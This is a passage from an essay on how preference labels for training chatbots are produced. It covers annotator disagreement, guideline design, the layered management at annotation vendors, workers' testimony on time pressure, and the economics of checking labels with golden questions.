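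The definition of consensus is also broad. One principle favoring an answer is enough if the others favor neither, and each of the 21 principles favored neither answer on more than half the pairs in both datasets. An answer could therefore win by consensus just because it sounded less like professional advice, and an annotator who rejected it for a good reason missing from the list would count as arbitrary. A longer list would leave fewer cases of indifference but would probably produce more conflicts, so the 15 to 20 percent figure applies only to this list.

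The comparison between annotators and reward models is more reliable, because GPT-4o's errors affect both sides. But it treats all of a dataset's annotators as one. If half of them always put safety first and the other half always put helpfulness first, the result would look like a single annotator who wavers between the two.

### An American phone number

An annotator can also go wrong by applying a principle that almost everyone shares. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at OpenAI in which annotators ranked replies to users who had written about self-harm. Some annotators favored replies that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other regions. The paper presents this as an example of annotators falling back on "personal biases" when instructions give too little detail. It doesn't report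 where the annotators lived or why they favored those replies.

It seems most likely that the annotators acted in good faith. They knew that a person in danger needs someone to call, recognized a number that works in the United States, and rewarded the reply that gave it. If so, much like the person who walks around the vase, they filled the gap with what their own community expects. The result was right only for American users.

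The mistake would also be hard to catch. American reviewers would probably approve the same replies, and annotators from one country could agree with each other almost perfectly. A sentence saying that users may live anywhere would probably have prevented it, but someone would have had to anticipate the problem. Mu and colleagues say that fixing such problems often means relabeling the data or collecting more, which was one reason they tried having an AI grader apply rules.

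### Asking for a view or imposing one

Whether the hotline choice was a mistake depends on what OpenAI was asking for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of guideline. A descriptive guideline invites annotators to give their own views. A prescriptive guideline asks them to apply the single view it sets out, whether or not they share it. A researcher studying opinions about hate speech needs a descriptive guideline, while a social media company enforcing its content policy needs a prescriptive one.

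In their experiment, 60 annotators labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They worked in three groups of 20, each with different instructions:

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa (agreement beyond chance) |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? With detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
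| The same question, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The third group had instructions to apply criteria, but its members agreed no more than people who were giving personal opinions, and they disagreed about much the same posts. Telling annotators to follow a standard had little effect until the guideline spelled the standard out.

In the surgical images experiment, by contrast, fuller text made no significant difference. This may be because people disagree less about what a surgical instrument is than about what is hateful, so there was less disagreement for fuller text to reduce. However, the experiment with tweets measured only agreement, and 20 people can agree on a label that the author of the guideline didn't want. A yes-or-no question about a tweet is also simpler than a comparison of two long answers.

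When a guideline asks annotators only for their own view, they can fail by being careless or dishonest, but not by having an unusual view. Under a prescriptive guideline, disagreement is a sign that somebody misapplied the instructions or that the instructions need work. Röttger and colleagues warn against failing to choose between the two kinds of guideline, because the resulting data neither represent a range of opinions nor reflect one consistently applied policy.

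Labs' guidelines often combine fixed rules with room for the annotator's own judgment. InstructGPT's guidelines set priorities but left borderline cases to the annotator's own preference as a user. Under that instruction, an American annotator could properly choose the American hotline. Even where a guideline is prescriptive, Röttger and colleagues accept that annotators will have to use personal judgment to fill gaps. They mention that the guidelines for Facebook's moderators ran to 300 pages.

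### Facts and violations

The form of the question also affects annotators' judgments, even when the rule stays the same. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, including Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, tested this in *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023) with four simple codes they invented: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and a policy for online comments. An item broke a code if it had any of three features. For example, a dog might be too large.

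Some participants said only whether each feature was present, and the researchers then worked out whether the item violated the code. Others read the code, said whether the item violated it, and picked out the features that justified their answer. Each code had 2,000 images or comments, and 20 people labeled each item under each condition.

People who judged features produced more violations than people who judged violations, though the two methods should logically give the same result. The gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. Participants who judged violations were also less likely to say that a feature was present, for 11 of the 12 features. The gap remained when the researchers told people who judged features what the judgment was about, such as whether clothes suited an office.

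The difference carried over into models. Those trained on the feature labels predicted too many violations and lost as much accuracy as if the researchers had added errors to 20 to 40 percent of the training labels.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people give the benefit of the doubt when a judgment might hurt someone, whereas a factual mistake only misdescribes the world. Nobody suffers when an annotator marks down a chatbot's answer, so the gap could be smaller in preference labeling. But labs break broad judgments into narrower questions, as OpenAI did when it stopped asking whether an output was "potentially harmful". If software then combines the narrow answers into a verdict, that verdict may be harsher than the one the annotators would have given.

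### Where annotators part ways

Chatbot answers can differ in many respects at once. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each. The researchers also obtained the high-disagreement pairs that NVIDIA had left out of its original release. After setting aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences, they found that annotators favored different answers in 39 percent of MultiPref and 24 percent of HelpSteer2.

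They then read samples of these disputed pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten types. A pair could have more than one cause. The most common types are listed below.

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one reasonable meaning | 20% | 22% |
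| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements between annotators come from individual preferences rather than mistakes. That seems plausible for layout and taste, but the evidence is weaker than the percentages make it appear. The researchers judged the cause of each disagreement themselves, and when three of them sorted the same 50 pairs from each dataset, they agreed moderately, with a kappa just under 0.6. A hurried annotator who picks the longer answer without reading it could also be mistaken for someone who values detail.

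A guideline could address many of these causes of disagreement. A lab could say how long answers should be and when to use headings, though the clause might not be worth the effort. If the lab leaves these matters open, an ordinary reward model's scores won't show that annotators disagreed. Zhang and colleagues found that such models scored disputed pairs about as decisively as pairs on which annotators agreed, even after training on every individual label. The size of the gap between two scores was slightly worse than chance at identifying disputes. Models that predict a range of scores for each answer did modestly better.

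### Carelessness, a different reading or a different value

A label is wrong for a lab's purposes if the lab would have preferred the other answer. Suppose the lab would have chosen A in the ibuprofen example because a wrong dose is worse than a missing warning. An annotator could have chosen B for at least three reasons, and each would usually leave different evidence.

| Why the annotator chose B | If the pair comes back weeks later | Reason the annotator gives | After the lab clarifies the clause |
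|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness: did not check the dose | May choose A | Vague, or one the annotator later rejects | Chooses A only if paying attention |
| Different reading: thought a missing warning counted as inaccuracy | Chooses B again | Accuracy | Chooses A |
| Different value: thinks the warning matters more than the lab does | Chooses B again | The danger to the kidneys | Still thinks B is better, but may record A |

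The patterns in the table are inferences, but researchers have tried each kind of evidence. The simplest is repeating a question. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research in which people gave answers without holding any stable opinion. In its analysis of existing ratings, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts.

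But even careful annotators can be inconsistent when a choice is close. An annotator may have no real preference between two polite greetings and still have to choose one. In the repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, consistency was low where people had first called an answer only "slightly better". The researchers tested their models only on the "much better" choices.

Consistency also doesn't prove that an annotator has understood the guideline. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each could be consistent in their own answers, because each has a genuine preference about a different quality. An annotator who favored the US hotline would probably pass a repeat test too.

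Asking annotators for reasons helps distinguish a mistake from a considered judgment. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and explain every label. At least a month later, the annotators judged all the explanations, including their own, without names attached. They upheld 88.6 percent of their own explanations, but 37.6 percent of the 500 items had at least one label that none of the annotators who had chosen it still upheld.

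When the researchers removed explanations that their own writers had rejected, agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some apparent differences of opinion were therefore errors, but others remained after the errors were removed. The researchers had chosen disputed items, so error rates in ordinary work may be lower. The annotators also saw everyone's explanations before judging their own, and some may have changed their minds because a colleague made a better argument. In paid work, a careless annotator could write a plausible reason afterwards, or have a chatbot write it.

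Discussion is the best way to tell whether annotators disagree because they read the guideline differently or because they hold different values. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) cites two earlier systems for online workers. Revolt used workers' disagreements to find ambiguous concepts and sharpen definitions, and MicroTalk improved accuracy by having workers argue over contested items. If two annotators settle what "accuracy" covers and then choose the same answer, they had probably read the word differently, but if they still choose different answers, they probably differ in their values. Agreement after a discussion isn't conclusive, because some people give in just to end an argument.

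Missing knowledge doesn't fit well in the table. An annotator who doesn't know the maximum dose of ibuprofen will choose B every time and give a sensible reason about kidneys, even though they understand the guideline perfectly. Clarifying the clause would not help this annotator, who needs a reference book.

### Does it help to call labeling interpretation?

Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, describes all these choices in terms of hermeneutics, the philosophical study of how people understand texts. In this account, what a principle such as "avoid harm" requires becomes definite only in relation to a particular case, so annotators interpret the principle each time they assign a label rather than looking up a complete meaning and applying it.

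This goes further than the economic account, in which gaps exist only because clauses are expensive and a rich enough lab could close nearly all of them. If every new clause also needs interpreting, some discretion will remain however much the lab spends. Razeghi offers no new data for this claim and relies on the findings of Buyl and colleagues. The experiment on facts and violations is arguably better support, since people saw different features in the same picture once they had a rule to apply. Even if interpretation is unavoidable, a good guideline can leave annotators much less of it to do. Detailed guidelines raised agreement about hateful tweets from about 73 to 94 percent.

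Razeghi also distinguishes between judging a fixed set of answers and judging what a model writes for itself. Faced with the ibuprofen question, a chatbot might ask whether the user has kidney disease. If neither answer in the dataset does this, no label on the pair can show how often the chatbot will ask, or whether the lab would want it to. The paper adds a mathematical limit on how far the two kinds of test can differ:

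difference in average loss ≤ 2 × largest possible loss × distance between the two distributions of answers

Loss measures how badly an answer violates the lab's aims. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common. The inequality is correct but gives little information about chatbots, because a model will almost never reproduce a long answer from a dataset word for word. The distance is therefore close to 1, and the formula allows any difference.

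The most practical suggestion is to record why an annotator put one principle above another, as a judge does in a written opinion, so that others can review the decision. This would be expensive. The four annotators in *VariErr NLI* each spent about 41 hours on two rounds of work, or roughly 20 minutes of combined time per item. At that rate, 50,000 items would take more than 16,000 hours. A lab could afford this only for a sample. The pairs on which annotators disagree would be a sensible place to start, but sampling only those would miss cases like the hotline, where annotators may all agree.

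## How the vendor's own organization changes the lab's instructions

At most vendors, an annotator who isn't sure whether a missing kidney warning counts as inaccuracy can ask someone, usually a reviewer or team leader and seldom the researcher who wrote the guideline. The answer may settle the question for a whole team without the lab learning that anyone asked.

### The right to decide and the power to decide

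The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole described the general problem in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). Formal authority is the right to make a decision, while real authority is effective control over it, which depends on who has the relevant information. A boss who hasn't looked into a question will often approve whatever a better-informed subordinate suggests, if their interests are reasonably close.

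In their model, the boss learns enough to choose with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. When the boss has the formal right to decide, the subordinate's choice still prevails with probability:

(1 − E) × e

Suppose a lab's researchers look into 5 percent of doubtful pairs, and annotators form a definite view on 80 percent. Annotators then decide 76 percent of the doubtful pairs, and nobody has a considered view on another 19 percent. In the model, nothing happens with those pairs, but in practice an annotator still has to label them.

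The lab could investigate more pairs, but that takes time, and subordinates who expect the boss to overrule them have less reason to find out the answer. Aghion and Tirole also point out that subordinates gain real authority when the boss is overloaded or the decision is urgent, and both conditions are common in labeling.

Unlike a boss and subordinate in one organization, a lab and its vendor split the formal decision rights between them. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) describes how Anthropic hired its own crowdworkers online for its 2022 research. By the time of Claude 3, in 2024, the company was relying on outside platforms "responsible for engaging and managing data workers". Under this arrangement, the lab decides what a good label is, but the vendor can easily undo that decision through its choices about who does the work, how much training they get and, often, how fast they must go.

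### Two annotation companies in 2019

Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) observed this division for *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* during several weeks at two annotation companies, one in Buenos Aires with about 200 data workers and one in Sofia with three salaried employees and about 60 freelancers. They conducted 24 interviews, including some with managers at larger companies in Iraq, Kenya and India and with staff at a Berlin firm that buys labeled images. The study predates today's chatbots and covers only image labeling. The researchers also chose companies with clear hierarchies because they expected decisions to be easier to trace there.

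Each company had reviewers and quality analysts above the annotators, often with team leaders or project managers in between. A reviewer in Buenos Aires said that when she couldn't answer a question, she asked the team leader, who asked the quality analysts, who asked a contact at the client. At both companies, people took their doubts to superiors more often than they discussed them with each other. The companies kept little record of who had decided what.

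A Spanish client wanted annotators in Sofia to outline and classify damage to cars, and sent step-by-step instructions with example pictures. The labeling company's founder explained the instructions in English, and a project manager, Ali, translated for the annotators, who spoke mainly Arabic. Ali also answered their questions, reviewed their work every day and called them into the office when their labels diverged. He therefore had a good deal of real authority over what counted as a scratch or a dent, though he didn't know what the client wanted the labels for and hadn't asked.

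Another client told the Sofia team to sort faces by sex, age and ethnicity, using a short list of ethnic labels such as "Caucasian" and "Latino". The visiting researcher expected this to be difficult, but the annotators found it easy, and Ali remembered it as a project "nobody asked me about". A process for passing questions upward doesn't help when the instructions make a doubtful judgment look obvious, because annotators see nothing to ask about.

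A prospective client asked the Buenos Aires team to count vehicles at a gas station but left the team to choose the categories. The team was unsure whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed their own category. "We try to guess what the client would value the most," the quality analyst said. To save time, each annotator counted only one category, so nobody checked the count. The analyst said the client would not have paid for a second count.

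Miceli and colleagues see these cases as exercises of power, in which paying clients impose arbitrary meanings that workers come to accept as natural. This criticism is strongest for the face images, because the people pictured have an interest in how a company classifies them. It is weaker when a lab uses a prescriptive guideline because it wants annotators to apply the lab's own view. Annotators are then doing their job when they try to work out what the client would want, but they need enough information to guess well.

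### Following the ibuprofen question

The following table shows how a similar chain might work in preference labeling. The last column is an inference from the fieldwork and the more recent accounts discussed below.

| Step | Who may settle a doubt | Who often settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Lab writes the guideline | The lab | The lab, for the cases it thought of |
| Vendor manager briefs the team | The lab | The manager, by choosing examples, translating and setting the pace |
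| Annotator labels the pair | The annotator where the guideline leaves room, otherwise the lab | The annotator, if no question occurs to them or asking takes too long |
| Reviewer checks the label | The reviewer, within the guideline | The reviewer, if the lab sees only the corrected label |
| Question goes back up | The lab | The first person who feels able to answer it |

Vendor staff can keep most annotators' questions from reaching the lab, even when they are being helpful. If annotators ask about 200 of 1,000 doubtful pairs, and a reviewer, a team leader and a quality analyst in turn each answer 70 percent of the questions they receive and pass on the rest, about five will reach the lab. Many of the staff's answers may be right, but the lab can't use the questions they answered to improve its guideline.

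### The chain in language-model work

In *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks*, IBM researchers Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues (2025) compared annotators they could talk to with annotators they could reach only through a vendor. Both groups wrote conversations with a chatbot that looks up documents before it answers. They asked hard questions, searched for better source passages and corrected the chatbot's answers. This is more demanding than choosing between two answers, but both tasks depend on a shared idea of quality.

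Seven annotators worked inside IBM and could message the researchers at any time. Another 40 worked for an outside company, whose representative met the researchers once a week. The representative brought the annotators' questions to the researchers, took batches of answers back, and could choose how to pass them on.

| Average per conversation | Vendor, pilot | IBM, pilot | Vendor, main task | IBM, main task |
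|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 7.6 |
| Answers corrected | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Different source passages | 4.5 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 17.1 |

The IBM and vendor groups did similar work in the pilot. Both improved after the researchers explained that they wanted harder conversations, but the IBM group improved far more. Reviewers later accepted 87 percent of the IBM group's conversations and 69 percent of the vendor's, although the vendor had already rejected 309 of its first 800. The reviewers were themselves IBM annotators, so they may have favored their own group.

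The intermediary doesn't account for the whole gap. Most of IBM's annotators had at least five years' experience, while most of the vendor's annotators who answered a survey had less than three. IBM also paid its own annotators by the hour, whereas the vendor's earned a fixed sum per accepted conversation and so had less reason to write long ones. But length doesn't explain every difference, since IBM's annotators corrected about 92 percent of the chatbot's answers and the vendor's corrected about 71 percent.

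The best evidence about the chain itself is that the researchers never heard from the vendor's annotators about the quality of the training materials. Yet many of the faults in those annotators' early conversations came from difficulties that the IBM annotators had already raised directly. The researchers used the IBM group's comments to rewrite the vendor's instructions.

*MENLO* (2025), a project on how natural chatbot answers sound in 47 languages, also gave vendor annotators less contact than its expert annotators, with one live question session a week instead of two or three. Both groups had a shared log for difficult questions, which at least gives a lab a record of what people found unclear. The project compared each vendor's labels with the experts' to find systematic misreadings.

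Some vendors have annotators settle disagreements among themselves. The Guardian interviewed ten current and former workers at GlobalLogic, which supplies Google with people to rate its AI products, for an article that the sociologist Antonio Casilli (2025) reposted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. One worker described meetings in which two annotators who had disagreed were supposed to reach a consensus. She said the more domineering one "bullied the other into changing their answers". If this is typical, the more forceful annotator decides the answer rather than the better-informed one, and Google can learn little about its guideline from their agreement.

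The article also describes an instruction that may have changed between Google and the annotators. In December 2024, Google added an exception to its policy on prohibited uses of AI for cases where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm. In April 2025, GlobalLogic gave annotators a document under which a model could repeat a user's hate speech without committing a safety violation, as long as it didn't produce the material itself. Google's exception is a standard that requires someone to weigh benefits against harm, while the annotators' rule can be applied almost mechanically. The article doesn't establish which company drafted the rule. Google said that its policies on hate speech had not changed.

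### Unclear metrics and too little time

The union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, which both campaign for better working conditions, collected the broadest recent testimony from American annotators. AWU-CWA organizes workers at Google's parent company and its contractors. The groups' report, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, presents a survey of 160 data workers and interviews with 15 of them, conducted between April and July 2025. The groups recruited participants through social media and worker networks, so dissatisfied workers may be overrepresented. Respondents worked for 28 vendors, and some moderated content or rated search results instead of judging chatbots.

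Only 14 percent of respondents said their employer had made completely clear what standards they had to meet to stay in good standing. Half called the standards somewhat unclear, and 36 percent called them very unclear. An annotator has to meet both the lab's expectations for a good label and the vendor's expectations for a good worker, and keeping the job depends on the vendor's. Nearly a third of respondents had been suspended. These figures don't directly measure how clear the labs' guidelines are.

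Time limits are the clearest example of the vendor's instructions conflicting with the lab's. Of the 69 percent who had to meet an average time per task, more than half said it was often too short for accurate work. More than 60 percent at least occasionally skipped a task or passed it to someone else for this reason. Rebecca Jackson-Artis, a writer, told the Guardian that managers at GlobalLogic first instructed her to put quality before quantity. Two months later, a supervisor asked her to "just get the numbers done". Even if a guideline ranks accuracy first, annotators can't reliably follow it without time to look up details such as a dose.

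According to the survey's summary, 87 percent of workers regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. That figure seems to include everyone who didn't answer "never". Forty-six percent said it happened at least several times a week. One GlobalLogic worker described a target of 97 percent accuracy, based on instructions that didn't cover many of the answers she had to rate.

Some of the pressure comes from the lab. In December 2024, Google told its contractors that annotators could no longer skip prompts they lacked the expertise to judge. They had to rate the parts they understood and add a note. An annotator who doesn't know the maximum dose of ibuprofen would have to rate the pair anyway, and the note would help only if someone read it. Another GlobalLogic worker, Andrew Lauzon, said in an interview quoted by AWU-CWA and TechEquity that annotators were told to ask Gemini,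 Google's own model, when they didn't know something, which would mean that in those cases Google was paying people to pass on its model's opinion.

The companies dispute parts of this account or decline to discuss it. Google told the Guardian that its suppliers employ the annotators and that their ratings are one of many measures of performance but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". GlobalLogic declined to comment. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) reports that workers are suing Scale AI over pay, employment status and disturbing content, and that the company told AFP it states its pay rates clearly, warns people about sensitive material and lets them stop working on it at any time. In these replies, neither Google nor Scale AI says whether annotators have enough time to follow the guidelines.

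### Working for "the client"

Subcontracting adds more layers. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, GlobalLogic uses at least seven staffing firms to employ some of its annotators. The Nation (2025) cites an estimate from someone who works with GlobalLogic's annotators that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors. Each contractor could interpret the same clause in its own way, and its annotators would have little chance to compare that interpretation with another contractor's.

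SOMO's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026) examines 30 intermediaries between technology companies and data workers. SOMO is a Dutch organization that investigates multinationals and wants technology companies to take responsibility for these workers. It used public information and did not survey workers itself. It found vendors that depended on a single client for between 14 and 48 percent of their revenue. Google accounted for about 30 percent of Appen's revenue when Google ended their contract in 2024, citing efficiency. Appen has said that big customers can "rapidly shift their spending priorities".

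A vendor in that position has reason not to annoy its client with questions. An intern at the Sofia company told Miceli and colleagues that clients would probably prefer a firm "that doesn't ask too many questions". She meant ethical questions, but a vendor might be just as reluctant to admit that it doesn't understand a guideline. Tech Policy Press reported that Amazon, which has 18 data work suppliers by SOMO's count, said it was "committed to continuous improvement" and worked with its suppliers.

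Confidentiality further limits what annotators know about a project. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026) describes Katya, a pseudonymous writer who worked for Mercor. She joined several hundred people writing prompts, ideal answers and detailed criteria for judging them. Managers referred only to "the client" and didn't tell her whose AI she was training or what the project was for. A GlobalLogic worker similarly told the Guardian, "We had no idea where it was going".

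Labs have legitimate reasons for secrecy. A guideline can show competitors what a lab is trying to improve, and annotators who know which company's model wrote an answer may rate it too generously or too harshly. According to SOMO, Amazon's cloud marketplace checks whether staff at the labeling vendors it recommends sign confidentiality agreements, but SOMO found no sign that it checks their working conditions.

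But an annotator can fill a gap sensibly without knowing the client's name. Knowing whether the users are pharmacists or the general public would help with the ibuprofen pair. Knowing which countries the users lived in would have helped with the replies about self-harm. A lab could disclose such facts while keeping its identity and plans secret. No experiment described here tests how much this would improve labels, though it would be easy to try.

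### What a vendor adds

A lab that dropped its vendor would have to do the vendor's work itself. Over the whole IBM project, the vendor's annotators produced about 5,000 conversations and the in-house group about 1,500. Rosenthal and colleagues also valued the wider range of questions a larger group could supply. They recommend having the vendor's annotators write conversations and the in-house group review them, which uses the vendor's larger workforce without giving the vendor the final decision on quality.

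According to Wang and colleagues, Scale AI and the translation company Translated hired and managed the annotators for NVIDIA's preference dataset and obtained their consent. Translated also gave annotators a human representative to contact and a way to appeal bad ratings. Few research teams could quickly set this up for thousands of people in many countries. Appeals also help protect quality, because reviewers can be wrong. A former worker at Outlier, a Scale AI subsidiary, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a reviewer without business expertise had marked down their answer on business, and that managers suggested they make up for it by completing more tasks.

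Management can also improve the work, which may partly explain why labeling companies' employees did so much better than Mechanical Turk workers in the surgical image experiment. Some annotators in Miceli and colleagues' study welcomed clear direction and found it stressful to work without it. The lab also isn't always better informed than the vendor. Lambert notes that a lab without an established training process may take a long time to give its vendor the information needed to improve the data.

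A vendor's consistency can be dangerous, however, because a manager who misreads a clause can teach the same mistake to 200 annotators, and shared mistakes damage a reward model the most. A lab could look for shared mistakes by sending the same pairs to two vendors that train their annotators separately, but it would still miss any that both vendors made, as could easily happen with the American hotline.

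## Checking labels and paying for them

A lab can check labels by comparing them with another vendor's labels for the same pairs, with answers it already knows, with the same annotator's earlier choices, or with an expert's judgment. These checks find different mistakes and differ greatly in cost. The choice of check matters more once the lab or vendor ties pay to the result, because annotators then have a reason to do whatever scores well on the check.

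### Four ways to check a label

The lab or vendor mixes golden questions, which are test items with known answers, into ordinary work. A repeated item is a pair that the same annotator has labeled before. Overlap means giving the same pair to several annotators. In an expert audit, someone who knows the lab's aims relabels a sample of the finished pairs.

| Check | Compares the label with | Good at finding | Likely to miss |
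|---|---|---|---|
| Golden question | An answer the lab already knows | Random clicking, skimming, missing knowledge | Misreadings of unclear rules |
| Repeated item | The annotator's own earlier label | Random clicking | Any habit the annotator applies every time |
| Overlap | Other annotators' labels | One annotator who differs from the rest | Mistakes most annotators share |
| Expert audit | A fresh judgment by the expert | Misreadings of the guideline | Whatever the expert also misreads, and pairs outside the sample |

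Suppose a lab buys 1,000 labels at $1 each. Adding 50 golden questions costs $50 for labels it doesn't need, plus the time to prepare them, though the lab can reuse the questions until annotators start to recognize them. Repeating 50 items also costs $50. Having three people label every pair instead of one adds $2,000, but the lab can train on the extra labels. Having an expert check a sample of 50 pairs costs $500 if the expert earns $100 an hour and spends six minutes on each pair.

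Golden questions also suit a contract better than the other checks, because anyone can count how many test items an annotator got right. A vendor could promise a minimum score, and a court could enforce that promise. This makes only a narrow part of quality verifiable.

### A test with twenty golden questions

Suppose a vendor hides 20 golden questions in an annotator's work and sets a pass mark of 17. If the annotator answers each question correctly with probability a, independently of the others, the chance of passing is the sum of the chances of getting exactly 17, 18, 19 and 20 right:

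P(pass) = Σ C(20, k) × a^k × (1 − a)^(20 − k), for k = 17 to 20

C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 20. An annotator who is 95 percent accurate passes about 98 percent of the time, and one who is 75 percent accurate passes about 23 percent of the time. An annotator who answers by coin toss passes about once in 800 attempts.

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) quotes a contractor for several AI companies who either chose answers at random or picked the worst one on purpose. If the contractor did this for long, at least some projects either don't use golden questions or are slow to act on the results.

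Suppose a careful annotator thinks a missing safety warning counts as inaccuracy, when the lab meant it to count only as incompleteness. This misunderstanding affects a tenth of ordinary pairs, and the annotator gets nearly all of those wrong. If the golden questions include only clear cases, such as an answer with the right dose against one with a dangerous dose, the annotator still gets 95 percent of them right, the same score as a colleague who understood the rule, and passes about 98 percent of the time.

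The vendor can't mark an unclear case in the test unless somebody knows the lab's answer, and once the lab has settled on one, it can just tell the annotators. Until then, a golden question about that case would penalize annotators for a fault in the guideline. Unclear cases might still be useful in a test that doesn't affect pay, because if half the team fails the same item, the lab learns that its guideline has a problem.

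Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, give another reason to use clear cases. If careful people would split evenly over a pair, the label doesn't show whether an annotator thought about it or guessed. Their examples include a pair of long, competent answers about the history of the bed. They recommend golden questions whose answers are certain and which look like the rest of the work. They suggest using between a few tens and a hundred, because annotators can get around a small set more easily.

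To find such questions, they use a reward model to estimate the probability that people would prefer each answer, and keep the pairs where that probability is furthest from 50 percent. Among the tenth of pairs where the model was most certain, its choice matched the recorded human preference more than 90 percent of the time in most of the six datasets they tried. Human experts can then remove bad items. This is cheap, but it fills the test with pairs that are easy for an existing model, where a lab least needs human judgment.

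### Base pay, a bonus and hidden effort

Liu, Cai and colleagues also ask how well a bonus for passing such a test can control an annotator's effort. They use a principal-agent model, in which the lab can't see effort and has to infer it from n golden questions. The lab announces a base payment and a bonus, the annotator decides how hard to work, and the lab pays the bonus if its estimate of the annotator's effort passes a test. Each side wants to maximize its own payoff:

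annotator's payoff = value of the pay − cost of effort

lab's payoff = value of the labels − pay

The lab faces two constraints. The participation constraint is that the annotator must expect to do at least as well by taking the job as by turning it down. The incentive constraint is that the annotator will choose the level of effort with the best payoff for them, so the lab can get careful work only by making its payoff to the annotator higher than that of careless work.

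The 20-question test illustrates the constraints. Suppose a batch pays $40 plus a $10 bonus for passing, and the annotator would want $6 for the extra effort of being 95 percent accurate instead of 75 percent. Being careful raises the chance of passing by about 76 percentage points, which is worth $7.60 on average. That is more than $6, so the annotator will be careful. With a $5 bonus, the gain would be only $3.80, and the annotator would skim. Even with the $10 bonus, the job is worth only about $44 to a careful annotator after subtracting the effort, so the annotator will turn it down if other work is worth $45.

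However, an annotator can ease off slightly instead of being either careful or careless. The next table shows why a longer test doesn't automatically prevent this.

| Annotator's accuracy | 20 questions, pass mark 17 | 200 questions, pass mark 170 | 200 questions, pass mark 186 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98% pass | Almost 100% pass | 92% pass |
| 90% | 87% pass | 99% pass | 9% pass |
| 75% | 23% pass | Under 0.1% pass | Almost none pass |

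On a 20-question test with a pass mark of 85 percent, an annotator whose accuracy slips from 95 to 90 percent is about 12 percentage points less likely to earn the bonus. On a 200-question test with the same pass mark, the difference is only one point. The longer test measures accuracy better, but it also lets annotators slip almost to the pass mark with little risk of losing the bonus. To keep them at 95 percent, the lab has to raise the pass mark close to 95 percent, and then 8 percent of the annotators who maintain that accuracy will lose their bonus through bad luck.

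That bad luck costs the lab money, because most people dislike uncertain pay and want compensation for it. Liu, Cai and colleagues proved that, with the best possible bonus of this kind, the lab's shortfall shrinks at this rate as n grows:

Θ(1/√(n log n))

The shortfall is the difference between what the lab gets and what it would get if it could see effort directly. Θ means that, for large n, the shortfall stays within constant multiples of the expression that follows. Going from 100 to 400 golden questions would reduce the shortfall to about 44 percent of its original size. More questions would help far more if annotators didn't adjust their effort to the test. The risk of a wrong verdict would then fall exponentially, so if 100 questions left a 1 percent risk, 400 would leave a risk of about one in 100 million.

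Paying in proportion to the test score works better by this measure. The shortfall then shrinks like 1/n, where n is the number of questions, so a 400-question test leaves a quarter of the shortfall of a 100-question test. But a bonus with a pass mark gives the lab firmer control over the level of effort and is simpler to explain.

The model assumes that the lab knows how much the annotator dislikes effort and risk, which real labs can only guess. It also defines effort by how closely labels follow the preferences of careful people in general, so it does not cover an annotator who works hard but misunderstands the guideline.

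### The experiment on Prolific

Liu, Cai and colleagues tested their advice on golden questions with 90 annotators hired through Prolific, an online platform for recruiting research participants. Each annotator chose the safer answer in nine pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. Two of the pairs were golden questions, and the other seven also had fairly clear answers. Everyone received a base payment and could earn a bonus of half that amount by getting both golden questions right.

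For 45 annotators, the two golden questions looked like any other pair. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to select a particular response, a common attention check in surveys. The researchers then compared accuracy on the remaining seven pairs.

| Type of golden question | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked like ordinary work | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
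| Told annotators what to select | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking questions separated better annotators from worse ones by 11.1 points, compared with 7.0 for the other questions, as the theory predicts. But over seven pairs, those gaps are less than one answer per person and half an answer per person. With only 45 people in each group, the difference between the gaps could easily be chance.

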